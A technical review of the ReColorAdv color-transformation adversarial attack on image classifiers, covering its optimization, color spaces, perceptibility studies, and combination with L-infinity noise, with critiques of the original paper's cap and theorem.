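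ReColorAdv then updates the stored numbers with the Adam optimizer. Adam divides a running average of each number's recent gradients by their typical size, so each number moves by roughly the learning rate or less per step, however steep the loss is. At Laidlaw and Feizi's learning rate of 0.001, a number that moves the same way on all 100 steps covers about 0.1, and the cap in RGB is 0.1. A number that reverses even once stops short, so a 100-step search can end before it reaches the cap. In their published experiments, Laidlaw and Feizi run 100 steps to make pictures for adversarial training and 300 to test a network.

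After every update, the attack clips the shifts to the cap. The loss does not fall steadily, so ReColorAdv returns the picture from the step with the lowest loss, which may not be the last.

### What the smoothness penalty does and doesn't prevent

Laidlaw and Feizi found the hard smoothness condition difficult to enforce directly. The RGB lattice has 45,000 pairs of adjacent points, and correcting one pair can make another violate the condition. ReColorAdv uses the penalty instead, so the calculation no longer needs the limit $\epsilon_{\text{smooth}}$, and the paper reports no value for it in the experiments. The only hard limits on the functions ReColorAdv tests are the cap and the lattice spacing, which together allow one lattice point to shift by +0.1 while its neighbor shifts by −0.1.

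The formula penalizes such differences without ruling them out, and it measures roughness slightly differently from the condition. Because the penalty adds up unsquared distances, a shift that changes by 0.2 across a single cell gets the same penalty as one that changes by 0.02 across each of ten cells in a row. A hard limit of 0.02 per cell would forbid the first and allow the second. Squaring the distances would make the penalty for the sudden change ten times as large as for the gradual one.

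Multiplying every color by 0.9, a mild darkening that hardly anyone would mind, changes the shift by about 0.0042 between each pair of neighboring lattice points. The sum counts every pair twice, so the penalty is 45,000 × 2 × 0.0042 × 0.05, or about 19. Moving a single lattice point by 0.1 in one channel, while its six neighbors stay where they are, gives a penalty of 6 × 2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.06, around 300 times less. In the cat example, fooling the network lowers the adversarial loss by 5. The penalty for the darkening is larger than that, so the search would gain nothing from it, but 80 isolated changes would add a penalty of only 4.8. If the code averages over the pairs instead of summing them, both penalties shrink, but their ratio stays the same.

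Laidlaw and Feizi report this kind of roughness in CIELUV. With many levels of L, the attack sometimes recolored the light and dark parts of one object very differently, such as turning the light parts of a white car green and its dark parts purple. They kept the penalty's weight at 0.05 and reduced L to 16 levels. With fewer levels, neighboring lattice points are farther apart, so a function that obeys the cap cannot change its shift as quickly from one shade to the next. The coarser lattice is therefore a hard constraint that enforces smoothness, though Laidlaw and Feizi introduce it as a regularizer.

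A soft penalty also makes the set of recolorings tested depend on the network. Multiplying all of a network's scores by ten would leave its answers unchanged, but fooling it would then lower the loss in the cat example by 50 instead of 5, so the search would accept about ten times as much roughness. A threat model is supposed to fix which changes an attacker may make to a given picture, regardless of the network. With ReColorAdv, two networks with the same robust accuracy may have been tested on somewhat different recolorings. An evaluator could easily impose a hard limit by shrinking all the shifts by a common factor until the roughest pair met it, but a single rough pair would then weaken the whole recoloring.

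### More stored numbers than pixel values

A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers, and ReColorAdv's RGB lattice stores 15 times as many. On images this small, ReColorAdv has more values to adjust than an ordinary L-infinity attack, even though it applies the same color function to every pixel.

Each of a picture's 1,024 pixels depends on eight lattice points, so at least 7,433 of the 15,625 points have no effect on the picture. In real photographs, many pixels also share lattice points. Sky, fur and asphalt each fill a small region of color space with many pixels, and pixels in the same cell average the same eight corner shifts. If no two pixels shared a corner, only the penalty would keep the attacker from choosing every pixel's shift separately. Within a cell, the cap alone keeps similar colors fairly close together, because two colors that differ by one level of red can differ by at most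 about five levels in the shift of any channel. But five levels of extra contrast for every level of difference is still enough to turn a faint gradient into visible bands.

Larger pictures give the attack less freedom to change pixels independently. The Inception-v4 network that Laidlaw and Feizi attack on ImageNet takes pictures of 299 by 299 pixels, or 268,203 numbers, nearly six for each number in the lattice. Even if the colors of the 89,401 pixels were spread evenly over the 13,824 cells, each cell would contain six or seven pixels. In a real photograph, the occupied cells contain many more.

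On an ImageNet picture, the lattice makes many pixels change color together. On a CIFAR-10 picture it links fewer pixels, so keeping the recoloring uniform depends more on the penalty, whose weight is 0.05 in every experiment. This is a reason for caution about the CIFAR-10 results, which make up most of the numerical evidence on ReColorAdv. Some of the attack's success there may come from separate changes to small groups of pixels rather than from a recoloring that a viewer would call a tint. Rerunning the attack without the penalty, and with a much coarser lattice, would show how much of the success comes from such changes.

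### How far may a color move in CIELUV?

The paper's account of the CIELUV cap contains an inconsistency that affects the size of the attack. Laidlaw and Feizi rescale the three coordinates with

$$(c_1, c_2, c_3) = \Big(\frac{L}{100},\; \frac{U+100}{200},\; \frac{V+100}{200}\Big)$$

and set the cap to 0.06 for each. For L that is 0.06 × 100 = 6 units, as the text states. For U and V the text gives 3 units, but under the printed scaling 0.06 corresponds to 0.06 × 200 = 12. A cap of 3 units would require a bound of 0.015.

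The figure of 3 may be a simple error, since U and V span twice as many units as L here, and halving 6 instead of doubling it gives 3. But a box that extends 12 units each way in U and V has 16 times the volume of one that extends 3. The printed scaling also lets U and V change twice as much as L, which reverses the design that Laidlaw and Feizi describe, in which lightness may change more than hue and colorfulness because people notice it less. We can't tell from the reported accuracies which cap the experiments used, because a strong attack is plausible under either. If the code clips changes in the rescaled coordinates at 0.06, as the paper describes, the experiments used the larger cap.

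The scaling also has a smaller problem. Laidlaw and Feizi intend it to bring every coordinate between 0 and 1, but the most vivid colors a screen can show fall outside that range. Pure red has a U of about 175, which becomes 1.375, and pure blue has a V of about −130, which becomes −0.15. An implementation has to decide how to treat colors beyond the edge of the lattice, such as by giving them the shift of the nearest edge point. This affects few pixels in most photographs, but a photo of a stop sign or a red truck could have many such pixels.

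Readers can check the cap and the sign of the loss in the code that Laidlaw and Feizi released as *ReColorAdv*, which is also the source to use for the cap in CIELUV units. The code builds on *mister_ed*, an open library of attacks for the machine-learning software PyTorch, and includes a script that runs the attacks from the paper's main CIFAR-10 experiment, alone or in combination, against any saved network.

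### Results on networks without a defense

Laidlaw and Feizi used the search to attack a ResNet-32, a 32-layer network trained normally on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy fell from 92.2% to 3.0%, so the attack fooled it on about 97% of the pictures it had classified correctly.

The number and size of the steps account for some of this. In the earlier version of the paper, Laidlaw and Feizi ran only 100 steps at test time, and the network's accuracy was 5.3% under the CIELUV attack and 8.3% under the RGB attack. With ten times the learning rate, those figures dropped to 3.8% and 5.1%. This fits the arithmetic above, since 100 steps of 0.001 are barely enough to reach the cap.

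Even so, ReColorAdv was weaker than the attacks it was meant to complement. In the same early experiments, StAdv left the network with 2.2% accuracy, and an L-infinity attack with the usual budget of 8/255 left it with 0.0%. Two reviewers of Laidlaw and Feizi's paper noted this, though one thought the less noticeable changes could make up for it. If the numbers stored in the lattice had let the attack move every pixel separately by up to 25/255, it should also have reached 0.0%, since an L-infinity attack does so with about a third of that budget. Shared colors, the penalty and the short search must therefore have limited the attack to some extent, even on tiny pictures.

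Removing color from the input did not help. Laidlaw and Feizi trained another ResNet-32 that first converts images to grayscale, so the attack could affect it only through brightness. Its accuracy before the attack was lower, at 87.9%, and the CIELUV attack reduced it to 6.1%, close to the color network's 5.3%, so the attack evidently does not depend on changes in hue.

The paper's evidence on ImageNet consists of example photographs that Inception-v4 misclassifies after recoloring, each shown beside its original and a magnified picture of the difference. These examples show that the search can succeed on large photographs, where many pixels have to share each stored color, but a few chosen successes don't show how often it fails. The released code includes a script that runs ReColorAdv on ImageNet against a ResNet-50, which can be used to measure the failure rate for that network.

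## Which color space works better, and can people see the change?

ReColorAdv limits a recoloring by measuring distances between colors, so the color space determines which changes count as small. Laidlaw and Feizi ran the attack in RGB and in CIELUV, and reported that the CIELUV version fools networks more often and alters pictures less visibly. Their accuracy figures support the first claim. They judged visibility by eye, and a later study with human judges found that people notice the recoloring quite often.

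### From RGB to CIELUV

RGB gives the settings for a screen's red, green and blue lights, and equal steps in those settings can look very unequal. CIELUV, introduced in 1976, was designed to correct this. Its L coordinate runs from 0 for black to 100 for white. U runs roughly from green to red and V from blue to yellow, and both are zero for any gray.

The conversion first turns each stored channel value $c$, between 0 and 1, into an amount of light, because screens don't emit light in proportion to the stored values:

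$$R = \Big(\frac{c_R + 0.055}{1.055}\Big)^{2.4},$$

with the same formula for $G$ and $B$ and a straight line for very dark values. It then forms three weighted sums:

$$\begin{aligned} X &= 0.412R + 0.358G + 0.180B \\ Y &= 0.213R + 0.715G + 0.072B \\ Z &= 0.019R + 0.119G + 0.950B \end{aligned}$$

$Y$ is the amount of light weighted by the eye's sensitivity, in which green counts for about ten times as much as blue. Lightness depends on $Y$ alone, and U and V measure how far the color's proportions lie from those of white:

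$$L = 116\,Y^{1/3} - 16, \qquad u' = \frac{4X}{X+15Y+3Z}, \qquad v' = \frac{9Y}{X+15Y+3Z},$$

$$U = 13L\,(u' - 0.198), \qquad V = 13L\,(v' - 0.468).$$

The formula uses a cube root because a little extra light is easier to see against a dark background than a bright one. Near black, it uses a straight line instead. Multiplying by $L$ shrinks the differences between dark colors, whose hues are hard to tell apart.

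A medium gray has all three channels at 128, and changing each by 25 levels stays just inside the attack's RGB cap. Raising all three gives a slightly lighter gray, while raising red and blue and lowering green gives a dusty purple. The two changes are the same size in RGB by any of the usual norms. In CIELUV, the lighter gray is about 10 units from the original and the purple about 41, which matches what a viewer sees much better.

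CIELUV also separates lightness from color. Raising only the green channel of that gray by 25 levels increases L by about 7 units, while raising only the blue channel by the same amount increases it by less than 1. An attacker working in CIELUV can change a color's lightness without changing its hue, or the reverse, by moving along a single axis.

### Why lightness gets fewer lattice points

Laidlaw and Feizi gave the CIELUV lattice only 16 levels of L, half as many as of U or V, after the white car came out part green and part purple. The lit and shaded parts of one object differ mainly in L, so a color change that varies with L is most likely to split an object into patches. Colors that differ in U or V more often belong to different objects.

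Suppose the car's hood has an L of 95 and its shaded door an L of 60. With 32 levels of L, about eleven lattice cells separate them, and the search can adjust the shades in between almost one by one. With 16 levels, about five cells separate them. The coarser axis makes a two-colored car less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the cap alone would still allow opposite shifts five cells apart, such as one toward green and one toward purple, which lie in nearly opposite directions from white in the U and V plane.

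Laidlaw and Feizi let lightness move more than hue because they found lightness changes less noticeable. Aydin, Sen and colleagues (2021), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift*, assume the opposite, that people are more sensitive to distortions of brightness than of color. Image and video compression relies on this by storing color less precisely than brightness. The 2021 attack resembles StAdv, but it moves each pixel's color and leaves its brightness in place.

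They tested it on 77 people, who compared ten photographs with altered or unaltered copies, side by side and without a time limit. People called the copy the same as the original in 87% of identical pairs, 78% of pairs with shifted color and 51% of pairs altered by StAdv. (The paper counts 1,860 answers, but 77 people judging 30 pairs each would give 2,310, and the percentages fit the larger number.)

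Both premises can be right because they concern different changes. Shifting fine detail distorts edges, which appear mostly as differences in brightness. Recoloring leaves edges in place, and a uniform change in lightness looks like a slightly different exposure, which viewers are used to. Neither paper directly compared uniform changes in lightness and hue.

### Which attack is stronger?

Laidlaw and Feizi attacked each of their CIFAR-10 networks in both color spaces, using 300 steps:

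| Network | Clean accuracy | Under RGB recoloring | Under CIELUV recoloring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.2% | 5.9% | 3.0% |
| Trained against StAdv | 82.7% | 16.9% | 8.0% |
| Trained against L-infinity noise | 84.8% | 74.9% | 50.6% |
| TRADES | 84.4% | 81.3% | 59.2% |
| Trained against CIELUV recoloring | 88.7% | 43.5% | 45.8% |

The CIELUV attack is stronger than the RGB attack against every network except the one trained on it. The gap is small for the undefended network, which fails under almost any attack, and large for the two networks trained against pixel noise. RGB recoloring lowers the TRADES network's accuracy by only 3 points, while CIELUV recoloring lowers it by 25. Someone who tested that network only in RGB would conclude that recoloring hardly affects it.

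An attack can be stronger simply because its cap is looser, and the two caps are hard to compare because Laidlaw and Feizi set them by eye, judging that they allow similar total amounts of change. The conversion formulas allow a rough check. The paper's CIELUV cap can be read two ways, and the larger reading is 6 units for L and 12 for U and V. Under that reading, for grays from fairly dark to fairly light, the CIELUV attack can reach a range of new colors only about a third the size of the RGB attack's, and nearly all of it lies inside the RGB range. Under the smaller reading, 3 units for U and V, the range shrinks much further. So for muted colors, the CIELUV attack's greater strength does not come from a looser cap, though vivid colors may behave differently.

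The smoothness penalty is a more likely reason. Its weight is the same in both color spaces, but a change in lightness moves one coordinate in CIELUV and all three in RGB. By the published formula, darkening every shade by 6% adds about 11 to the loss in RGB and about 6 in CIELUV. The penalty therefore discourages such changes more strongly in RGB.

That would also explain why the gap widens for the networks trained against noise. Adversarial training tends to make a network less confident, so its class scores are closer together. Fooling it then lowers the loss by less, which gives the penalty relatively more influence. Running both attacks without the penalty would test this explanation. If it is right, the RGB results understate how vulnerable those networks are to recoloring within the RGB cap.

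### Other color spaces and simpler functions

Laidlaw and Feizi tried several variants on an undefended network with 92.3% clean accuracy. They used only 100 steps, so the figures for the standard attacks are a little higher than those above.

| Variant | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| HSV′ | 2.1% |
| YPbPr | 2.6% |
| CIELUV | 4.4% |
| RGB | 8.2% |
| RGB with a different cap for each channel | 8.4% |
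| CIELUV, each coordinate changed separately | 8.4% |
| RGB, each channel changed separately | 9.3% |

YPbPr comes from video. Y is a weighted sum of the stored red, green and blue values, and Pb and Pr express how far blue and red differ from Y. The hue in HSV jumps from 1 back to 0 at red and is undefined for gray, so gradient descent works badly with it. HSV′ approximates HSV by placing colors in a six-sided pyramid, which avoids most of the jumps.

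YPbPr and HSV′ both gave stronger attacks than CIELUV, but Laidlaw and Feizi preferred CIELUV because distances in the other two don't track perceived differences. They give neither the caps for these variants nor any measure of how visible the results were, so the extra strength may come from larger changes. Still, all three spaces give brightness its own axis and gave stronger attacks than RGB, as one would expect if the penalty restricts brightness changes in RGB.

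The variant with separate RGB caps lets red change by up to 0.1, green by up to 0.05 and blue by up to 0.15, because the eye is more sensitive to green. Halving the limit on green barely weakened the attack.

The variants with separate coordinates help to settle whether the attack succeeds on CIFAR-10 by changing small groups of pixels separately. The version with one curve per channel uses only 75 numbers, and its red curve changes similar red values in similar ways, regardless of a pixel's position or its green and blue values. Accuracy under this simpler attack was still only 9.3%, compared with 8.2% under the full attack. Most of the success against undefended networks therefore doesn't depend on the extra freedom of the lattice.

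The joint function matters more in CIELUV. Changing L, U and V separately left accuracy at 8.4%, compared with 4.4% for the joint function. The joint function can lighten a red car while darkening a green lawn of equal lightness, whereas a separate curve for L must lighten or darken both.

### Why removing the color doesn't help

Converting every picture to grayscale did not stop the attack in Laidlaw and Feizi's early 100-step tests and did no better in the published 300-step tests. Without adversarial training, the grayscale network had 88.3% clean accuracy, about 4 points below the color network. Its accuracy was 4.1% under CIELUV recoloring, compared with 3.0% for the color network, and 5.3% under RGB recoloring, compared with 5.9%.

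Even after adversarial training against CIELUV recoloring, the grayscale network was less accurate than the color network. The grayscale network reached 38.9% under the attack and 85.8% on clean images, compared with 45.8% and 88.7% for the color network.

Converting images to grayscale fails as a defense because much of the recoloring remains after the conversion. A cap of 6 units of L lets a gray pixel change by roughly 13 to 17 levels, about twice the usual L-infinity budget. The attacker also has more control than someone who adjusts the brightness of the gray image directly, because the color function acts before the conversion and can lighten reds and darken greens that would have turned into the same gray. The network also loses color information that might have helped it recognize the object.

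Grayscale conversion should work better against an attack that doesn't change brightness, such as the one by Aydin and colleagues. But they found that it lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures from 93.7% to 86.3%, and on a set of larger photographs from an adversarial-attack competition from 92.6% to 79.5%. Laidlaw and Feizi probably lost less accuracy because they trained their networks on grayscale pictures from the start.

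### How often people notice

In 2019 Laidlaw and Feizi described ReColorAdv's changes as "imperceptible" and said that their RGB cap of 0.1 left images "almost indistinguishable" from the originals. As evidence they offered example pictures and LPIPS distances, but they did not test whether other people could see the changes. One photograph, recolored both ways, has bright green blotches in the RGB version and looks natural in the CIELUV version.

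Two years later, Laidlaw and colleagues published such a test in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw one picture for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and another picture for a second, then said whether the two pictures were the same. Some pairs contained a photograph from ImageNet-100 and an attacked version of it, in random order. The researchers made each attacked version against a network trained to resist that attack. Other pairs showed the same picture twice, and workers called only 4.1% of these different, so careless answers were rare.

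The study covered seven attacks, each at a small, a medium and a large bound, and collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. These are the results for ReColorAdv and for L-infinity noise:

| Attack | Bound | Pairs called different | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 2/255 | 7% | 30.4% |
| L-infinity | 4/255 | 11% | 44.3% |
| L-infinity | 8/255 | 39% | 55.7% |
| ReColorAdv | 0.03 | 14% | 14.8% |
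| ReColorAdv | 0.06 | 42% | 30.8% |
| ReColorAdv | 0.12 | 75% | 71.1% |

If the study used CIELUV, its medium bound of 0.06 equals the 2019 cap, and people noticed the change at that setting in 42% of pairs. If it used RGB, the 2019 cap of 0.1 lies between the medium and large bounds, so the share would be between 42% and 75%. Either way, the change was not "imperceptible". Each row has roughly 670 answers, too many for chance to explain the difference between 42% and 4.1%.

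The idea behind the attack, that a uniform change to the whole image can be larger than separate changes to each pixel before people notice, holds up in a weaker form. A bound of 0.06 lets a gray pixel move by about 15 levels in either color space. People noticed recoloring at that bound in 42% of pairs, and L-infinity noise of 8 levels in 39%. At a bound of 0.03, or about 8 levels, they noticed recoloring in 14% of pairs, and noise of 4 levels in 11%. Applying one function to the whole picture therefore seems to let an attacker make changes about twice as large at similar visibility. The 2019 RGB cap was higher, at about three times the L-infinity budget.

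At the medium bound, people noticed ReColorAdv's changes in 42% of pairs, compared with 11% to 17% for the other four attacks that don't use a neural distance. Laidlaw and colleagues describe bounds with the same label as similarly perceptible across attacks, which is roughly true of those four but not of ReColorAdv. Their ImageNet-100 accuracy tests use the medium bounds, so they compare a fairly visible recoloring with noise that people mostly miss.

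At similar visibility, ReColorAdv also succeeded less often than pixel noise. When each attack was tested on a network trained against it, ReColorAdv at 0.03 fooled the network on 14.8% of pictures, while noise of 4/255 did so on 44.3%. This means that the strength of ReColorAdv in the 2019 experiments came partly from changes that many people would have seen. The lower rate doesn't show that recoloring is harmless, because recoloring may be easier to train against.

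The study probably makes the recoloring look more visible than it would be in practice, for two reasons. First, it attacked a hardened network, which takes larger changes to fool than an ordinary one. With an ordinary network, the search can stop adding to the recoloring once the network misclassifies the image. Second, participants saw the original just before or after the altered picture. Most people who see an attacked photograph have no original to compare it with, and may not find a slightly warm or dark picture odd.

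### Pictures judged on their own

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) studied whether people can spot an attacked picture without seeing the original. Participants judged three color attacks, but not ReColorAdv. The first, by Hosseini and Poovendran, changes hue and saturation. cAdv feeds a picture through a colorization network and alters the color hints that the network receives. *Natural Color Fool* recolors regions of a picture using colors typical of such regions in real photographs. The study also included three attacks that use diffusion models, the technology behind most image generators.

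Their participants first had to pass a test for color blindness and pick out the modified picture in at least five of six practice pairs. Each then rated 50 real photographs and 50 attacked ones, mixed together, on a scale from −2 for "definitely modified" to +2 for "definitely real". In total, 346 people completed the study. The researchers called an attack imperceptible only if they had evidence that the average ratings of real and attacked pictures differed by no more than 0.2. This is a stricter standard than failing to find a difference, which can easily happen in a small or careless study.

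| Attack | Average rating, attacked | Average rating, real | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation | −1.06 | 0.92 | 14.2% |
| cAdv | −1.67 | 0.92 | 30.8% |
| *Natural Color Fool* | −1.69 | 1.03 | 92.2% |

All three failed by a wide margin, and so did the diffusion attacks. Even the least noticeable of the six had a gap of about 1.1 between real and attacked pictures. The most successful color attack against the network was also the most obvious to people. *Natural Color Fool* argues that color attacks usually look more natural than texture attacks, which may be true, but its own pictures were rated near the bottom of the scale. The cAdv result is less surprising because *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019), which introduced the attack, already reported that people found its larger color changes slightly less realistic.

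These ratings don't apply directly to ReColorAdv. Of the three attacks, the hue and saturation attack is the most similar to it, but ReColorAdv's cap rules out the larger hue shifts, so its pictures would probably score better, though how much better is unknown.

The conditions were also demanding, since the instructions told participants to count unusual coloring as a modification and half of the pictures were fakes. Fazlija and colleagues attacked a network that had trained against L-infinity noise of 4/255, and they suggest that its robustness may have forced the attacks to use cruder colors than in the original papers. A person scrolling past a single photograph would be much less suspicious. Still, three attacks valued for looking natural did badly when enough people judged them, which is a good reason not to take a researcher's own impression of a recolored picture as evidence.

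### Does LPIPS agree with people?

Laidlaw and colleagues also checked how well LPIPS distance matched their participants' answers. For each attack at each bound, they compared the average LPIPS distance between the original and attacked pictures with the share of pairs that people called different. The correlation was 0.94 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship) when they computed LPIPS with AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and nearly as high with a modern ResNet-50. Even when computed with an untrained network, LPIPS matched people's answers better than L2 distance did.

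Fazlija and colleagues got a much less encouraging result when they looked at individual pictures. They tested whether pictures that scored better on each of 15 measures comparing an altered image with its original, including LPIPS, also received higher ratings from people. None of the measures did so reliably for all six attacks. The most consistent, a neural measure called TOPIQ, reached a rank correlation of 0.46 for the hue and saturation attack but rarely exceeded 0.3 elsewhere, and its correlation was slightly negative for cAdv.

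The two findings are compatible because the studies averaged their results differently and asked people different questions. Large differences, such as the one between noise of 2/255 and a recoloring at 0.12, strengthen a correlation across attacks and bounds. Pictures from one attack differ less, so individual quirks matter more. Laidlaw and colleagues asked whether a picture differed from its original, which is what LPIPS measures, while Fazlija and colleagues asked whether it looked modified. A gray wall that turns pale blue may look real despite its distance from the original, but a face that moves the same distance toward green does not.

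LPIPS is therefore a reasonable way to choose bounds that make different attacks about equally visible on average, but it can't show that a particular recolored photograph would look unedited.

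## What does L-infinity noise add to a recoloring?

Recoloring can change colors by a large amount but must change all pixels of the same color in the same way, while L-infinity noise adds a small, separate change to each pixel. Laidlaw and Feizi prove that combining them can produce images that neither attack can produce alone. In their CIFAR-10 tests, the combined attack fooled networks far more often than either one did.

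### Composition and union

The combined threat model is a composition: the attacker recolors the picture and then adds noise to the result. With $\epsilon_1$ for the noise budget, the attacker can reach

$$t_{\text{comb}}(x) = \{(f(x_1)+\delta_1, \dots, f(x_n)+\delta_n) \;:\; f \in \mathcal{F},\; |\delta_i| \le \epsilon_1\},$$

as long as every value stays between 0 and 1. In RGB, with a cap of 0.1 and a noise budget of 8/255, one channel can move by about 33 levels in total.

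The union of the two threat models contains the recolored pictures and the noisy pictures, but no picture with both changes. The composition also includes pictures with both changes, and it contains the whole union because the attacker can leave the colors alone or set the noise to zero. A network's accuracy under the composition therefore can't exceed its accuracy under the union, provided that the search finds the worst picture each time.

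Accuracy against the combined attack can be much lower than union accuracy. Suppose a network scores "cat" 5 points above the next class for a picture of a cat, the best recoloring cuts that lead by 3, and the best noise cuts it by 4. The picture survives each attack alone, so it counts as a success in union accuracy. If the two effects simply add up, the combined attack cuts the lead by 7 and the network misclassifies the picture.

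Recent work on defenses often still uses the union. In *TaFD*, Xie, He and Fang (2026) test networks against a union of pixel noise and color attacks that includes ReColorAdv. Their defense predicts which kind of attack produced a picture and sends the picture to a matching part of the network. They train the predictor on pictures that each carry a single attack, so a picture with both pixel noise and a color change fits none of its categories cleanly.

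### Theorem 1

Laidlaw and Feizi's theorem concerns a grayscale picture with at least two pixels. The attacker may add noise of up to $\epsilon_1$ to each pixel, and may multiply all pixels by one number $c$ between $1-\epsilon_2$ and $1+\epsilon_2$, where $\epsilon_2$ is larger than $\epsilon_1$. They prove that if some pixel is brighter than $\epsilon_1/\epsilon_2$, both changes together can produce a picture that neither can produce alone.

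Take noise of 8/255, or about 0.031, and scaling of up to 10%. The brightness threshold is then 0.031/0.1, or about 0.31. Let the picture have two pixels, 0.2 and 0.5. The attacker darkens both by 10%, which gives 0.18 and 0.45, and then adds the full noise budget to the first pixel only:

$$(0.2,\; 0.5) \;\to\; (0.18,\; 0.45) \;\to\; (0.211,\; 0.45).$$

Noise alone can't produce this picture, because the second pixel has moved by 0.05 and the noise budget is 0.031. Scaling alone can't either, because the second pixel requires $c = 0.9$, while the first has become brighter and requires $c$ of about 1.06. The general proof follows the same steps with symbols instead of numbers.

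The first pixel moved by only 0.011 and the second by 0.05, so each change on its own is possible with one of the two attacks. Neither attack alone can produce the new picture, because it needs a large change in one place and a change in the opposite direction in another.

The brightness condition is stricter than necessary. Pixels of 0.2 and 0.3 both fall below the threshold, but the attacker can brighten them by 10% and add the full noise to each, giving 0.251 and 0.361. The second pixel has moved by 0.061, almost twice the noise budget, and grown by 20%, twice the scaling limit. This works for any picture that isn't completely black, but it relies only on adding the two budgets together, so the published proof is more interesting.

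### Where the statement fails

The proof starts from one picture, but the theorem applies to any set of pictures $S$ that contains a bright enough one. Laidlaw and Feizi define a threat model as a map from sets of pictures to sets of pictures, so $t_{\text{add}}(S)$ contains every picture that noise can produce from a member of $S$.

The theorem is false as stated. Let $S$ be the set of all possible pictures, which includes a bright one. Adding zero noise to every picture in $S$ already gives every possible picture, so the composition cannot add any more and the two sides are equal.

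The proof's error is in the step that rules out noise. That step assumes the noise was added to the original picture, (0.2, 0.5), but if the set is larger, the noise could have been added to any picture in it. If $S$ also contains (0.21, 0.45), changing one pixel by about 0.001 produces the supposedly unreachable picture.

Restricting $S$ to a single picture repairs the theorem. This doesn't weaken the attack, because an attacker always starts from one known picture. *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Manoj and colleagues, 2019) had already stated a similar result for one picture, combining L-infinity noise with a flow field that moves pixels slightly. If the noise budget is 8 levels and pixels may move by half a pixel, the result requires the picture to have one pixel that differs from all its neighbors by less than 8 levels, and another that differs from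 a pixel directly beside, above or below it by at least 16. Noise can change the first pixel more than movement can, and the second pixel less. Jordan and colleagues checked 384 random CIFAR-10 pictures and found both kinds of pixel in every one.

### The same result for any color function

Multiplying every pixel by one number is a very simple recoloring, and ReColorAdv allows much more. A similar result holds for a general family $\mathcal{F}$ if the picture has two pixels $a$ and $b$ of the same color $k$. Suppose that $\mathcal{F}$ contains a function $f$ that moves $k$ by more than $\epsilon_1$ in at least one channel. The attacker applies $f$ and then adds some noise $\delta \neq 0$ to pixel $a$ only:

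$$\tilde{x}_a = f(k) + \delta, \qquad \tilde{x}_b = f(k).$$

Recoloring alone can't do this, because it sends every pixel of color $k$ to the same new color, and the two pixels now differ. Noise alone can't do it either, because pixel $b$ has moved by more than $\epsilon_1$.

For every color, ReColorAdv's RGB family contains a function that moves at least one channel by 0.05 or more. If one of the color's channels is at 0.5 or more, reducing every channel value by a tenth moves that channel by at least 0.05. If all three are below 0.5, moving every value a tenth of the way toward white moves each of them by more than 0.05. Both functions are very smooth and stay within the cap of 0.1.

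For example, if the attacker darkens a picture by a tenth, two sky pixels of (120, 170, 220) both become (108, 153, 198). Noise can then raise the red value of one of them by 8 levels, to (116, 153, 198). Recoloring alone can't make the two pixels differ, and noise limited to 8 levels can't lower their blue values by 22.

If every pixel has a different color, the argument no longer applies, because a color function limited only by a cap on how far each color can move could imitate any noise pattern. Combining recoloring with noise would still allow larger changes, but mainly because the two budgets add up. Noise gives a recoloring attacker something new in large flat areas of color, such as sky or a painted wall.

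### Why the two effects add up

A larger set of pictures is useful to an attacker only if the network fails on the extra ones. A rough calculation shows why it often should. For small changes, a network's loss grows almost in proportion to the change. Write $g_p$ for how fast the loss rises as pixel $p$ of a gray picture gets brighter. Noise can push each pixel in its own best direction, so it raises the loss by about

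$$\epsilon_1 \sum_p |g_p|.$$

A recoloring has to push all pixels of one shade the same way. With a cap of $\epsilon$ and no smoothness limit, it raises the loss by about

$$\epsilon \sum_{k} \Big| \sum_{p \text{ of shade } k} g_p \Big|.$$

Xie and colleagues set up a more general version of this comparison, in which color changes can use only part of the network's sensitivity.

If two pixels of the same shade have loss gradients $g = 3$ and $g = 2$, noise of 8/255 raises the loss by 0.16 and a recoloring of 0.1 raises it by 0.5. If the second pixel has $g = -2$ instead, noise still raises the loss by 0.16, but the recoloring raises it by only 0.1 because it shifts both pixels equally and their effects partly cancel. Using both attacks adds the two increases, for a total of 0.66 in the first case and 0.26 in the second. Noise therefore adds the most, relative to recoloring alone, where pixels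 of the same color have gradients of opposite sign.

Part of this gain comes from giving the attacker two full budgets. Tramèr and Boneh removed that advantage by making the attacker split one budget, with a share $\beta$ going to one attack and $1-\beta$ to the other. They prove that, against a linear classifier, splitting the budget between two kinds of pixel noise is no better than choosing the stronger kind for each picture. Their argument extends to RGB recoloring. If a full recoloring gains $A$ and full noise gains $B$, a split gains $\beta A + (1-\beta)B$, which is never more than the larger of $A$ and $B$.

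Mixtures with rotations can do better even against a linear classifier. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh tested networks trained on both attacks in each pair. Splitting a budget between L-infinity noise and small rotations and shifts reduced accuracy from 65.7% under the union to 56.0%. Splitting it between L-infinity and L1 noise reduced accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%. To the extent that networks behave linearly, combining L-infinity noise with a recoloring should be more like combining it with L1 noise than with rotations and shifts, so the large drops that Laidlaw and Feizi report probably depend on giving each attack its full budget.

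### Searching for both at once

Laidlaw and Feizi don't finish the recoloring before they start on the noise. They adjust the stored colors $\theta$ and the noise $\delta$ together, following a method from Jordan and colleagues, who treat each attack as a layer placed in front of the network. The search looks for

$$\min_{\theta,\, \delta} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\big(f_\theta(x) + \delta\big) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}}(f_\theta),$$

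where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}}$ is the smoothness penalty. It applies only to the colors, so the noise can be as rough as the attacker likes.

At each step, the attack recolors the picture, adds the current noise and runs the network. One backward pass then gives the gradient for every pixel of the altered picture. The attack uses these gradients directly to update the noise, and updates the stored colors as it does without noise. On a CIFAR-10 picture, the noise adds 3,072 values for the attack to optimize.

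Searching for the recoloring and the noise together lets the attack choose colors that make the noise more effective. The earlier blind-spot attack by Zhang, Chen and colleagues fixed the brightness change before searching for noise, so it could not adjust the brightness to suit the noise.

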